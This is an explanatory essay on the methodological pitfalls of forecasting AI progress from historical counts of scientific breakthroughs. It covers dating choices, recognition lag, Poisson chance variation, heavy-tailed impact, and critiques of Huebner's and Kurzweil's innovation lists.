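# Why the pace of AI progress is hard to extrapolate: comparing scientific breakthroughs across historical periods

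## What it means to compare breakthroughs across periods

Forecasters of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, or how much it will speed up the rest of science, often start from how much people discovered in earlier periods. They usually compare breakthroughs, which are discoveries or inventions whose later effects are much larger than those of typical work in their field. Whether such a comparison can support a forecast depends on its method, and ordinary decisions about dates and counting can reverse the result.

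The most obvious way to forecast from the past is to extend a trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes how the economist Robin Hanson did this in 2012. Hanson asked AI experts how much progress the field had made towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, extended their answers forward, and estimated that reaching it would take a century or longer. Where there is no trend to extend, forecasters may still be able to use a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable stretches of time. A field with three breakthroughs in sixty years has a base rate of one every twenty years, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about it might expect an average of half a breakthrough in the coming decade.

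Years of past progress can also serve as a unit of measurement. The US Department of Energy's *Solar Achievements Timeline* estimates that the department's research accelerated the solar industry's progress by 12 years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same kind of unit when he writes of a "compressed 21st century". Such statements have a definite meaning only if the amount of progress per year was roughly constant throughout the period used as the reference.

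### From discovery to adoption

To count breakthroughs by period, we first have to decide which year each one belongs to. A discovery is the finding of a fact or effect in nature. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as its first commercialisation. He adds that a lag of several decades between the two is not uncommon. Adoption, the spread of the product or process among users, comes later still.

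Solar electricity shows how far apart the dates can be. In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel discovered the photovoltaic effect when his cell of two metal electrodes in a conducting solution generated more electricity in light. According to the US Department of Energy, the American inventor Charles Fritts described the first solar cells, made from selenium wafers, in 1883. In 1954 three researchers at Bell Labs developed a silicon cell that could run everyday electrical equipment. A year later Western Electric began selling commercial licences for the technology, and early products included a dollar-bill changer. Wide adoption took another two generations. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, from the energy think tank Ember, puts world solar generation at 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 and 2,778 in 2025. The 2025 figure works out at a little under 9% of the world's electricity.

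Someone comparing centuries could credit solar power to the nineteenth, the twentieth or the twenty-first. Even the invention has two possible dates, 71 years apart, and the choice depends on whether an invention has to work well. Early solar cells were too inefficient to be of much use, according to *April 25, 1954* (2009), a short history from the American Physical Society. That favours Bell Labs, though a historian of ideas would presumably pick Fritts.

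The four stages also did not happen in a neat order. Einstein's 1905 paper on the photoelectric effect, which helped to explain what Becquerel had seen, came after Fritts's cells. *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) traces the habit of putting invention before diffusion to a now-forgotten controversy among anthropologists over the role of each in cultural change. When the controversy was resolved, later scholars were left with a single sequence.

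Fagerberg quotes a related warning from Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg that an innovation has no precise date of entry into the economy, because later improvements may matter far more than the first version. The Bell Labs solar cell of 1954 began at 4% efficiency. A redesign in the 1970s cut the price from $100 a watt to $20, and researchers passed 20% efficiency in 1985. Dating solar power to 1954 assigns all of these improvements to a single year.

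### Four choices behind a rate

A claim about pace depends on more than the date of each breakthrough. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one breakthrough. The 4% cell and the 20% cell could be one or two, and a list could include writing once or several times because, as Fagerberg notes, different cultures invented it independently. The analyst then has to choose whether to weight all entries equally or give more weight to those with larger effects, when the period begins and ends, and whether to report a total or divide it by the population or the number of researchers.

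Suppose a field has produced nine discoveries, and an analyst in 2005 counts how many later works build on each one.

| Year | Discovery | Later works that build on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | A | 90 |
| 1924 | B | 20 |
| 1938 | C | 10 |
| 1951 | D | 15 |
| 1953 | E (an improvement on D) | 10 |
| 1962 | F | 20 |
| 1975 | G | 20 |
| 1984 | H | 15 |
| 1996 | I | 10 |

Suppose also that the field had 100 researchers on average in 1900–1949 and 400 in 1950–1999.

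One analyst counts every row as a separate discovery and weights them all equally. The total rises from three in the first half-century to six in the second, so the pace doubles. A second analyst merges E into D, weights each discovery by the number of later works that build on it, and divides the total by the number of researchers. The score falls from 120/100, or 1.2, in the first half-century to 90/400, or about 0.23, in the second, so the pace drops by about four-fifths.

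Neither analyst has made a mistake. The first wants to know how many discoveries are made, and the second wants to know how much a researcher's work yields. Weighting alone would reverse the order (120 against 90), as would dividing the plain count by the number of researchers (0.03 against 0.015). It is more awkward that shifting both windows by five years would also reverse it, with five discoveries in 1905–1954 and only four in 1955–2004. The second analyst's answer also depends heavily on A. Without it, the weighted totals are 30 and 90, and only the division by researchers keeps the earlier period ahead. The plain count of three against six is also weak evidence of a real difference, since discoveries arrive partly at random.

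If AI systems come to act as additional researchers, anyone forecasting AI progress needs to know how many breakthroughs an additional researcher yields, and how that yield changes as the number of researchers grows. A historical total of breakthroughs combines the yield per researcher with growth in the number of researchers.

### Recognition lag and right-censoring

Another problem with the weights in the table is that part of the gap between 90 and 10 may reflect only time. By 2005, other researchers had had 97 years to build on A and nine years to build on I.

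The time between a discovery and general agreement that it was important is its recognition lag. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) mentions the classic case of Gregor Mendel, whose work in plant genetics other scientists accepted only after three decades. The lag can also change over time. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) found that only about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, against about 60% after 1985. They suspect that breakthroughs in fundamental science have become rarer. They also consider the opposite explanation, that important discoveries have become more common while the number of prizes has stayed limited. They think this is less likely, partly because they see no recent advances on the scale of relativity, but the lag alone is consistent with both explanations.

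A standard correction for the lag between a discovery and its Nobel Prize would not help much, because the lag varies so widely. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he had done in the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won theirs eight years after developing the CRISPR gene-editing tool, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*.

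The lag also depends on whether we look at papers or patents. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2017) compares physics papers with US patents. Among those with at least three citations, papers took an average of 3.6 years to receive their first three, while patents took 24.9 years.

Recognition lag leads to right-censoring, in which breakthroughs from recent periods are undercounted because their effects have not yet appeared or been recognised. Right-censoring can also distort measures of how quickly new work is taken up. In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), the average time between an AI patent and the later patents that cite it is shorter for the more recent decade. The data end in 2019, so the longest lags for recent patents are missing, and the shorter average may not reflect faster uptake.

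The usual remedy is to count each item's effects over a period of the same length, so that older items don't get more time than newer ones. *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026), a study of how ideas in quantum computing spread, counts citations over the five years after each starting year. Its data come from a 2023 snapshot of the research literature, so the five-year counts are complete only for starting years up to 2018, and the main analysis leaves out 2019 to 2023. This avoids incomplete counts, but it also excludes the years forecasters most want to know about.

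A five-year window would also have missed Mendel. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) examines papers that won intense recognition only late, a pattern that the citation models of the time could not predict. Patents raise the same difficulty. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) points out that one cannot distinguish a delayed take-off from censoring by looking only at the observation window. A recent decade that seems to have few breakthroughs may have produced few, or its breakthroughs may not have been recognized yet.

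### Progress in AI and progress through AI

Progress in AI means better AI systems, while progress through AI means discoveries made in other fields with the help of those systems. People easily confuse the two, partly because progress in AI is much easier to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare systems. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance as methods improve.

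*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and its human authors checked it. Compute is an input to AI systems, so its growth does not imply that the number of new drugs or materials will grow at a similar rate.

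Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. AI may not repeat this lag, they add, because software spreads almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Access can indeed spread that quickly, but opening an account is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. Reorganising a laboratory around AI probably lies somewhere between the two.

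Better AI systems may also run into constraints that they do not ease. Fagerberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an aeroplane but lacked adequate materials and, above all, a power source. More ideas would not have enabled him to fly. *Science slow down* (2025), a post on a researcher's blog, similarly criticises people from software who expect their methods to work in molecular biology or quantum hardware. How much such constraints limit progress is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a good deal between fields such as mathematics and medicine.

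The number of discoveries made with AI is also an unreliable measure of how fast AI systems are improving. It could rise because scientists start using systems that have existed for years. It could stay flat despite rapid improvement if laboratories are slow to adopt new systems, or if nobody has yet recognised the discoveries made with them.

Progress in AI and progress made through AI are distinct, except in AI research itself. If AI systems came to do most of the work of building their successors, each improvement could speed up the next, a feedback loop that Sarma and colleagues describe. Even then, a forecaster would need separate evidence about how quickly the gains reach other sciences.

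### When a past rate licenses a forecast

We therefore need to establish when a past rate of progress justifies a forecast, which is a narrower question than whether science or AI is speeding up. At a minimum, the rate should measure what the forecaster wants to predict, over periods that have had comparable time to show their effects, and whatever produced the rate should continue to operate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier finding that technological progress is forecastable, but with an error that grows with the forecasting horizon. The same record may therefore support a forecast three years ahead but be nearly useless for one thirty years ahead.

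The hardest of these conditions to check is whether the causes will persist, and there are reasons to think they could either weaken or strengthen. *Science slow down* observes that people can discover how electricity works only once, and that discovering quantum mechanics does not mean similarly large discoveries will keep following. On that view, an impressive past rate may partly reflect the depletion of a limited supply of possible discoveries.

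Erdil worries about the opposite error. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but a bad one for tasks they cannot do at all. His evidence includes a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster who projected the listed abilities forward would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

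For tasks of that second kind, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which proves that the tasks are possible and gives some idea of the resources they require. He reaches a probability of at least 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He assumes that the computation needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's could fall anywhere in a range of at least fifteen powers of ten, with each power equally likely, and he calls this assumption conservative. Erdil may be right that extrapolation fails here, but his alternative needs a starting distribution that we can't get from any historical record.

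## Theory: why breakthroughs arrive unevenly and what a count can show

Almost any field has bursts of discovery and long quiet stretches. Chance would produce these even if the underlying rate of discovery never changed, so a particular burst or lull may not have a special cause. To tell whether discovery has sped up or slowed down, we first need to know how much unevenness to expect from chance.

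### Uneven arrival at a constant rate

The simplest model of chance arrival is the Poisson process, in which discoveries arrive independently of one another and are equally likely to arrive at any moment. Call the arrival rate, the expected number of discoveries per year, r. A window of T years then holds rT discoveries on average, and the probability that it holds exactly k is

(rT)^k × e^(−rT) / k!

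The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is also rT. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical gap between the actual and expected counts. If the expected count for a decade is 10, that gap is about 3.2, or 32%, but if the expected count is 1,000, it is about 32, or 3.2%.

The gaps between discoveries are irregular as well. At an average of one discovery per decade, about 18% of gaps last less than two years and about 14% last more than twenty. A historian could easily find a golden age and a dark age in such a record, even though the average rate never changed.

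Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, surveys the theory that economies move in cycles of about fifty years, and compares people who search for these cycles to gamblers who read patterns into a roulette wheel. He also describes a model, built with Lehnert, in which innovations arrive at a constant rate and investment flows towards the more profitable technologies. The simulated economy goes through long swings, with much of the movement in the 40-to-60-year range, but it has no fixed period. Long swings in an economy therefore don't require matching swings in the rate of innovation.

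Suppose a field makes ten discoveries in one decade and five in the next. If the rate did not change, each of the fifteen was equally likely to fall in either decade, like fifteen tosses of a fair coin. The chance that ten or more would fall in the first decade is 4,944 in 32,768, or about 0.15. Including splits at least as uneven in the other direction doubles this to about 0.30, so a field with a constant rate would show a contrast at least this large in about three comparisons out of ten. For the field with three discoveries in one half-century and six in the next, the same calculation gives 0.51.

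Counts of ten and five can't show whether the rate stayed the same or collapsed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the earlier rate to the later one runs from about 0.6 to 7.5, so the earlier decade could have been somewhat slower than the later one or several times faster. Larger counts help: forty discoveries against twenty is the same ratio, but if the rate were constant, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

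These probabilities also assume that the analyst picked the decades before looking at the data. At a constant rate of one discovery a year, a given decade has a 4.9% chance of reaching 16 discoveries or more. The chance that at least one decade in a century will do so is 39%, and people will write more about that decade than about the others.

### How long a change takes to show

Forecasters usually want to know whether the rate of breakthroughs has changed recently. Suppose they know that a field has averaged one breakthrough a year and suspect that the rate has risen. They then count breakthroughs for a set period and report an increase if the count reaches a threshold that it would reach less than 5% of the time at the old rate.

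| Years of waiting | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Chance of detecting a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 or more | 1.9% | 14% | 99% |
| 5 | 10 or more | 3.2% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% | over 99.9% |

A doubling takes about ten years to confirm with reasonable reliability. Until then, forecasters learn fairly little from seeing no alarm, because after five years they would still miss a real doubling almost half the time. A tenfold rise would almost certainly show within a year.

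The table is optimistic in two ways. First, forecasters rarely know the old rate and have to estimate it from a count that is subject to chance. Suppose they have only a count of ten discoveries in one decade and twenty in the next. If the rate hadn't changed, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.10, which most researchers would not accept as confirmation that the rate had changed.

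The table also ignores recognition lag. If the lag is twenty years, even a tenfold rise will go unseen for about that long. Forecasters could instead count something they can identify at once, such as solutions to problems posed in advance, but they would need a reason to think the problems solved are as important as the breakthroughs they first meant to count.

### Why the rate itself might vary

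Real counts can vary more than a Poisson process predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it usually means that the rate is changing or that discoveries trigger one another. If half of a field's decades are poor, with 5 expected discoveries, and half are rich, with 15, the average is still 10, but the variance is 35, with 10 from chance and 25 from the changing rate. An alarm set at 16 discoveries would then go off in about 22% of decades.

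Historical lists of innovations seem to be overdispersed, meaning that the counts vary more than they would if innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate. Researchers disagree about whether the lists also show a further pattern. *Breaking the waves*, by Silverberg and Bart Verspagen, supports only the weakest of several definitions of clustering, while de Groot and Franses (2005) fit overlapping cycles of 5 to 61 years in *Cycles in basic innovations*.

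The best-known explanation for clusters comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935) defines innovations as changes in methods of production that cannot be broken down into infinitesimal steps. His illustration is that adding mail-coaches, however many, never produces a railroad. He thought that the carrying out of innovations, which he distinguished from invention, happens in clusters. The first firm to do something fundamentally new has to overcome social resistance. Other firms then find it much easier to do the same thing, and similar things in other directions, so a first success produces a cluster. His example is the rise of the motor-car industry. He conceded that a fully persuasive argument would have to go much deeper, and asked readers to treat clustering as a hypothesis made to fit the facts.

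Later researchers mostly tested whether unrelated radical innovations occur close together in time, which Silverberg points out Schumpeter never claimed. Schumpeter's theory needs only a swarm of followers around one pioneer, but such a swarm is enough to distort a count. If pioneers arrive at a constant rate but each brings ten followers onto the list soon afterwards, the variance of the count is about eleven times its mean. An analyst could avoid this distortion by listing only the pioneers, if there is some way to identify them.

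The economist Simon Kuznets doubted the mechanism. In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles* (1940), a review of Schumpeter's later treatise on the subject, he asks why a gifted entrepreneur would stop after one success and wait for imitators to catch up. If the supply of possible innovations is unlimited, the entrepreneur could move straight on to another industry. Innovation would then flow in a continuous stream, which imitators would enlarge by a constant proportion. A shortage of entrepreneurial talent does not produce bunching unless the supply of talent varies over time.

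Kuznets then considers a possible repair to the theory, that opportunities for innovation come in bunches. England had several major inventions in textiles, iron and steam in the late eighteenth century, and then no comparable group until the steam railways of the 1830s. He finds this plausible only for the most momentous innovations, such as steam power and electricity. Even for those, the gap might have an economic cause, because inventors may not have turned to electricity until industry had used up the potential of steam. I think Kuznets has the stronger argument, but his objection still allows for bunching among the few largest breakthroughs, which are the ones that people who count breakthroughs look for.

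Gerhard Mensch proposed that economic downturns cause the bunching. As Silverberg describes the theory, firms neglect radical innovations while their existing technologies still make money, and adopt them reluctantly when profits fall. Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. If he was right, the same breakthroughs will look more clustered when dated by first commercialisation than when dated by invention.

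A major technology can also change the rate at which others arrive. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which is used across the economy and makes many further inventions possible. Economists have used this idea to explain why productivity growth rises and falls in many industries together, and why productivity may dip at first while firms learn to use the new technology. Silverberg reports that, in his work with Lehnert, innovative activity had almost no correlation with productivity growth at the time but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. This delay makes forecasting harder, because productivity growth may be slow just after a major breakthrough.

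The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. In his account the two are complementary. Microinventions produce most of the gains, but they run into diminishing returns unless a macroinvention opens up something new to improve. A steady record of improvement can therefore depend on a rare event that happened long before the record began.

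In Martin Weitzman's theory of growth, new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ideas give 45 possible pairs and twenty give 190, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. The eventual limit in his model is people's capacity to work through the combinations. This suggests that opportunities accumulate at an accelerating rate, but we can't predict from it when anyone will find the good ones. That can take a long time, as it did with the maser, a device for amplifying microwaves that preceded the laser. Its scientific and technological ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them, according to the writer Brian Potter, who draws on the historian Joan Bromberg and is quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

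### The case for gradual invention

An older view is that individual insights like Townes's matter much less than they seem to. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, natural selection and the telephone. If several people reach the same idea at about the same time, presumably anyone who knew enough could have reached it. Discovery would then follow from accumulated knowledge, which grows gradually.

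Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery* that a list of examples shows only that simultaneous discovery is possible. To find out how common it is, one also needs to know how many discoveries had no second discoverer. Clancy cites several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had anticipated their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. Structural biologists often deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, and these records show that two teams were working on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. American patent records give a far lower figure, about 0.02% of successful applications.

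In a thought experiment, Clancy applies these rates to an idea that a scientist drops. If the chance that someone else will publish it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years is 54–67%. An idea that looks important attracts more people, so its annual chance might be 10%, which would lower the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years to 12%. Scientists do seem to crowd into promising topics. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

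The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but I think the general picture is right. If one researcher misses an important discovery that people can see coming, plenty of others are likely to make it. Most other discoveries have little such backup. Timing depends most on particular people when a discovery turns out to be important but did not look it beforehand. Available solutions can also stay out of reach for a long time. Clancy gives the example of the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when, around the end of the Cold War, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

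The timing of a breakthrough is irregular even when several people could make it. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year once it comes within reach, the average wait is about ten years, but a wait of two or twenty years would be unremarkable. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that a breakthrough would eventually have happened without its discoverer, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the decade.

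A better argument for gradualism is that irregular events can add up to a regular total. If a year's progress consists of 100 equally important and independent advances on average, chance will typically move the total by 10%. With 10,000 advances, it will move the total by 1%, and a graph of progress will look like a smooth curve even though each advance was a small surprise. Silverberg notes that patent counts are relatively smooth while counts of radical innovations are extremely jumpy. A single process could produce both, because innovations vary continuously in size and small ones are far more common.

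### When one discovery decides the comparison

Averaging works only if no single advance dominates the total, but with breakthroughs, one often does. Their impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few breakthroughs account for much of the total. Suppose a field made ten discoveries in two decades, and we can somehow measure what each was worth.

| Decade | Value of each discovery | Count | Total value |
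|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1970s | 1, 1, 2, 40 | 4 | 44 |

The 1970s have the higher total value, at 44 against 12 for the 1960s. But if the discovery worth 40 dates from 1970, and a historian finds a notebook that moves it to 1969, the 1960s total rises to 52 and the 1970s total falls to 4. All the other discoveries together are worth only 16, so whichever decade contains the large one will have the higher total. The comparison therefore depends on the date of one event, which can be as debatable as the date of the first solar cell.

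Dividing the square of the total value by the sum of the squared values measures how much averaging such a record allows. Ten equally valuable discoveries would give 10. Here the result is 56² divided by 1,634, or about 1.9, so these ten discoveries carry about as much information about chance variation in the total as two equally valuable ones would. An analyst who reports a sample of ten overstates the evidence about fivefold.

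Collecting more data helps less than one might hope. Silverberg describes the sizes of innovations as highly skewed and possibly scale-free, which means that the same proportions hold at every size. If discoveries with ten times the impact are always one-tenth as common, discoveries of size 1 to 10 contribute as much to total impact in the long run as those of size 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. The largest discovery in a longer period will then tend to be larger, which raises the average impact per discovery. The last decade would look poor compared with the previous century even if nothing had changed, and dividing by the number of years would not fix this.

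Impact may be less extreme in practice. There may be a limit to how much a discovery can matter within one field, in which case the averages do eventually settle. But that could take much longer than the field has existed.

### Faster discoveries, less progress

Discoveries can also change in size over time. The rate of progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the average size of a discovery, so progress can slow even as the count rises. This could happen in a field where discoveries come faster and faster but each is half the size of the last.

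| Discovery | Wait since the previous one (years) | Value | Discoveries per year during the wait | Progress per year during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The number of discoveries per year quadruples in just over two years, but progress per year holds steady for the second discovery and then falls, reaching half its initial level by the fourth. If the pattern continues, the field will have made 82 discoveries by the end of its fifth year. The last 78 will together be worth less than the fourth alone, and total progress will never reach 2.

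Counting breakthroughs with a fixed threshold gives little warning before the count stops rising. With a threshold of 0.1, the first four discoveries qualify, and the graph of breakthroughs rises ever more steeply. The fifth is worth 1/16, or 0.0625, so neither it nor any later discovery qualifies. The rate of counted breakthroughs drops from its highest level ever to zero, although nothing unusual happened to the underlying process at that point. Whoever is counting will also be tempted to lower the threshold a little, since the fifth discovery is not so different from the fourth, and the acceleration would then appear to continue.

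Halving is a drastic assumption, and a gentler decline would take longer to detect. Discoveries could also become rarer but larger, so that the count falls even as progress speeds up. Measuring the size of discoveries as well as their number would address both problems, but right-censoring makes size hardest to measure for recent discoveries.

### When unevenness defeats a forecast

Whether this matters for a forecast depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The timing of the next breakthrough is nearly impossible to predict. If the field with three breakthroughs in sixty years has a constant rate of one every twenty years, there is a 61% chance of none in the next decade, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of more. But three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one breakthrough every 97 years to one every 7, so the chance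 of at least one in that decade could be anywhere from 10% to 77%.

A total that sums many advances of similar size is far easier to predict than one dominated by a few large advances. This is why a technology's measured performance can improve steadily for decades even though each improvement came from unpredictable research, and why an occasional jump in such a record deserves attention. If a few large advances account for most of a trend, as may be true of algorithmic progress in AI, an equally smooth curve is misleading because its continuation may depend on another large advance arriving on time.

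The advances also need to be independent. A war, a funding boom or a new general-purpose technology affects thousands of projects at once. If such an influence moves the yearly total by 20%, it will do so whether the total contains a hundred advances or a million. To average out these shared influences, a forecaster needs a record that spans many of them, and the historical record contains few. Schumpeter thought he could see long waves of 54 to 60 years in the economic record, which covered only about two and three-quarters of them. He warned that this did not justify much generalisation, and still less prediction.

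A longer forecasting horizon reduces the relative error from chance but makes changes in the rate more important. At one discovery a year, the typical chance error is 45% of the expected count over five years and 14% over fifty. But small differences in the trend compound. The historical series that Silverberg discusses imply that the arrival rate of major innovations grew by between half a per cent and one per cent a year, depending on the series. After fifty years, the rate would be 28% higher than today's if it grew by half a per cent a year, and 64% higher if it grew by one per cent.

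## Lists of discoveries and inventions

The most direct way to estimate how fast breakthroughs arrive is to count the entries by date in a published list of discoveries and inventions. Researchers who do this disagree even about the basic shape of the trend. One found a peak in 1873 followed by a long decline, another found a steep acceleration, and two others found overlapping cycles. The lists share many famous inventions, so much of the disagreement must come from how the researchers compiled and analysed their lists.

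### A peak in 1873

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) claims that the rate of innovation has peaked. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, started from Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's chronology of 8,583 important events in science and technology. He kept the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He called the result the rate of innovation and treated it as a measure of how innovative the average person was.

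He then compared two models. If technology has no limit, each new technology gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should grow exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should rise until technology is halfway there and then fall, tracing a bell curve. Because a larger population makes the curve taller and narrower, Huebner used this formula:

r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²)

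Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. He fitted the constants k₁, k₂, k₃ and μ to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003. The resulting curve peaks in 1873.

Multiplying r by P gives the expected number of events in a year. Adding up these yearly numbers over all time gives a finite total, which Huebner interpreted as the economic limit of technology, meaning everything that will ever be worth developing. By this calculation, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. Interviewed for *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), he compared technology to a tree whose trunk and major branches people have mostly found, leaving the twigs and leaves.

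Huebner also looked at the number of patents issued to US residents per capita, which peaked in 1916. He offered another explanation for both declines, that people are approaching a limit of the human brain. He listed AI among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

The economic limit depends heavily on the choice of curve. The area under this kind of bell curve is finite, so fitting one will produce a limit whether or not technology has one. A falling rate per person is evidence against exponential growth per person, but it could also occur if technology were unlimited and each new step were harder than the last, which is one of the possibilities the comparison leaves out.

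The starting date matters too. Huebner's data start in 1453, so his curve leaves out an earlier peak in the rate of innovation, which he mentions occurred in ancient history. The rate per person had therefore already fallen once and risen again, so the later decline need not mean that technology is nearly complete.

### What dividing by population does

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than the number of innovations. His formula shows how much dividing by population matters. The table combines his constants with standard population estimates and a projection for 2024.

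| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 23 |

Huebner's rate of events per person peaks in 1873, though that date is less precise than it sounds because the rate barely changes between 1850 and 1900. Without dividing by population, the same curve peaks around 1980, at nearly twice its 1873 level. The per-person curve falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages in 2024, but the world would still produce slightly more events that year than in 1873.

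The total falls after 1980, at the end of the data, where recognition lag has the most effect. A bell curve must eventually fall, so its shape also contributes to the decline.

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interprets the result as a decline in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. Suppose 0.5 billion people live in countries that innovate, at 40 events a year per billion people, and another billion live in countries that do not. The world rate is 20 events divided by 1.5 billion people, or 13.3 per billion. If the innovating population doubles to 1 billion and the rest grows to 5 billion, the number of events doubles to 40, but the world rate falls to 6.7 per billion even though innovators are as productive as before.

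Huebner knew of this problem and noted that his US patent series avoids it. He also argued that population was a conservative divisor. World income per person grew 9.62-fold during the twentieth century while population grew 3.77-fold, so dividing by income would make the decline 2.55 times steeper. But this mainly shows that a faster-growing divisor produces a steeper decline. Testing whether innovation has become harder would require dividing by the number of people trying to innovate, or by their effort.

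### Huebner's critics

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, challenged the patent series. Huebner's graph ends with an average for 1990–1999, which shows a noticeable upswing. According to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005), patents per person had fallen to half their peak by 1985 and recovered to 75% of it by 1999, and Smart found that newer data put them at 95%. A series that returns almost to its peak is poor evidence of an approaching limit. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent laws changed a lot over the period, so the recovery is not good evidence of renewed inventiveness either.

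Smart was more sympathetic to the count of events, but he thought it missed progress inside existing products. He told Adler that designing and manufacturing a modern car takes a great deal of computation, which people no longer see as innovation. Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether humans or machines innovate, and that an event chroniclers of technology do not notice is probably minor. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out any single improvement, but it fails when thousands of minor improvements add up to something large, because a chronicle that lists only notable events also omits their total.

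Kurzweil, an AI researcher and inventor, told Adler that the list was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. But the Adam Smith Institute cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley in which Huebner's numbers had a correlation of 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's claim, because it suggests that compilers broadly agree about which periods were rich in innovation. They could still share biases, since they learn about the past from many of the same histories. If both series were per person, dividing by population would also raise the correlation.

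Modis expected a gentler decline than Huebner did. He told Adler that the rate of change was then at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. That forecast depends on the curve being symmetrical, which cannot be established with data from before the peak.

### Acceleration in lists of milestones

Kurzweil's argument also relied on lists. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he supported the idea with lists of milestones that run from the origin of life to modern technology. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present. He used fifteen lists from different sources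 to show that he had not simply picked convenient milestones.

Critics object that compilers group distant events together and split recent ones apart. Agriculture may be a single entry, although people domesticated different plants and animals over thousands of years, while computing gets several entries within one lifetime. Covering recent events in more detail can make a steady pace look like acceleration. For example, if ten notable events happened every year, and a compiler listed all of those from one year ago, half of those from two years ago, a tenth of those from ten years ago, and so on, the list would show more events in more recent years even though the rate never changed.

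| How long ago | Events that happened | Events listed | Listed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 years | 9,000 | 23 | 0.026 |
| 10 to 100 years | 900 | 23 | 0.26 |
| 1 to 10 years | 90 | 23 | 2.6 |

The listed rate rises tenfold from each row to the next, although the true rate never changes. A compiler who used the same method in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, with the steepest rise just before 1900. Using fifteen lists does not remove the problem if their compilers all worked at roughly the same time.

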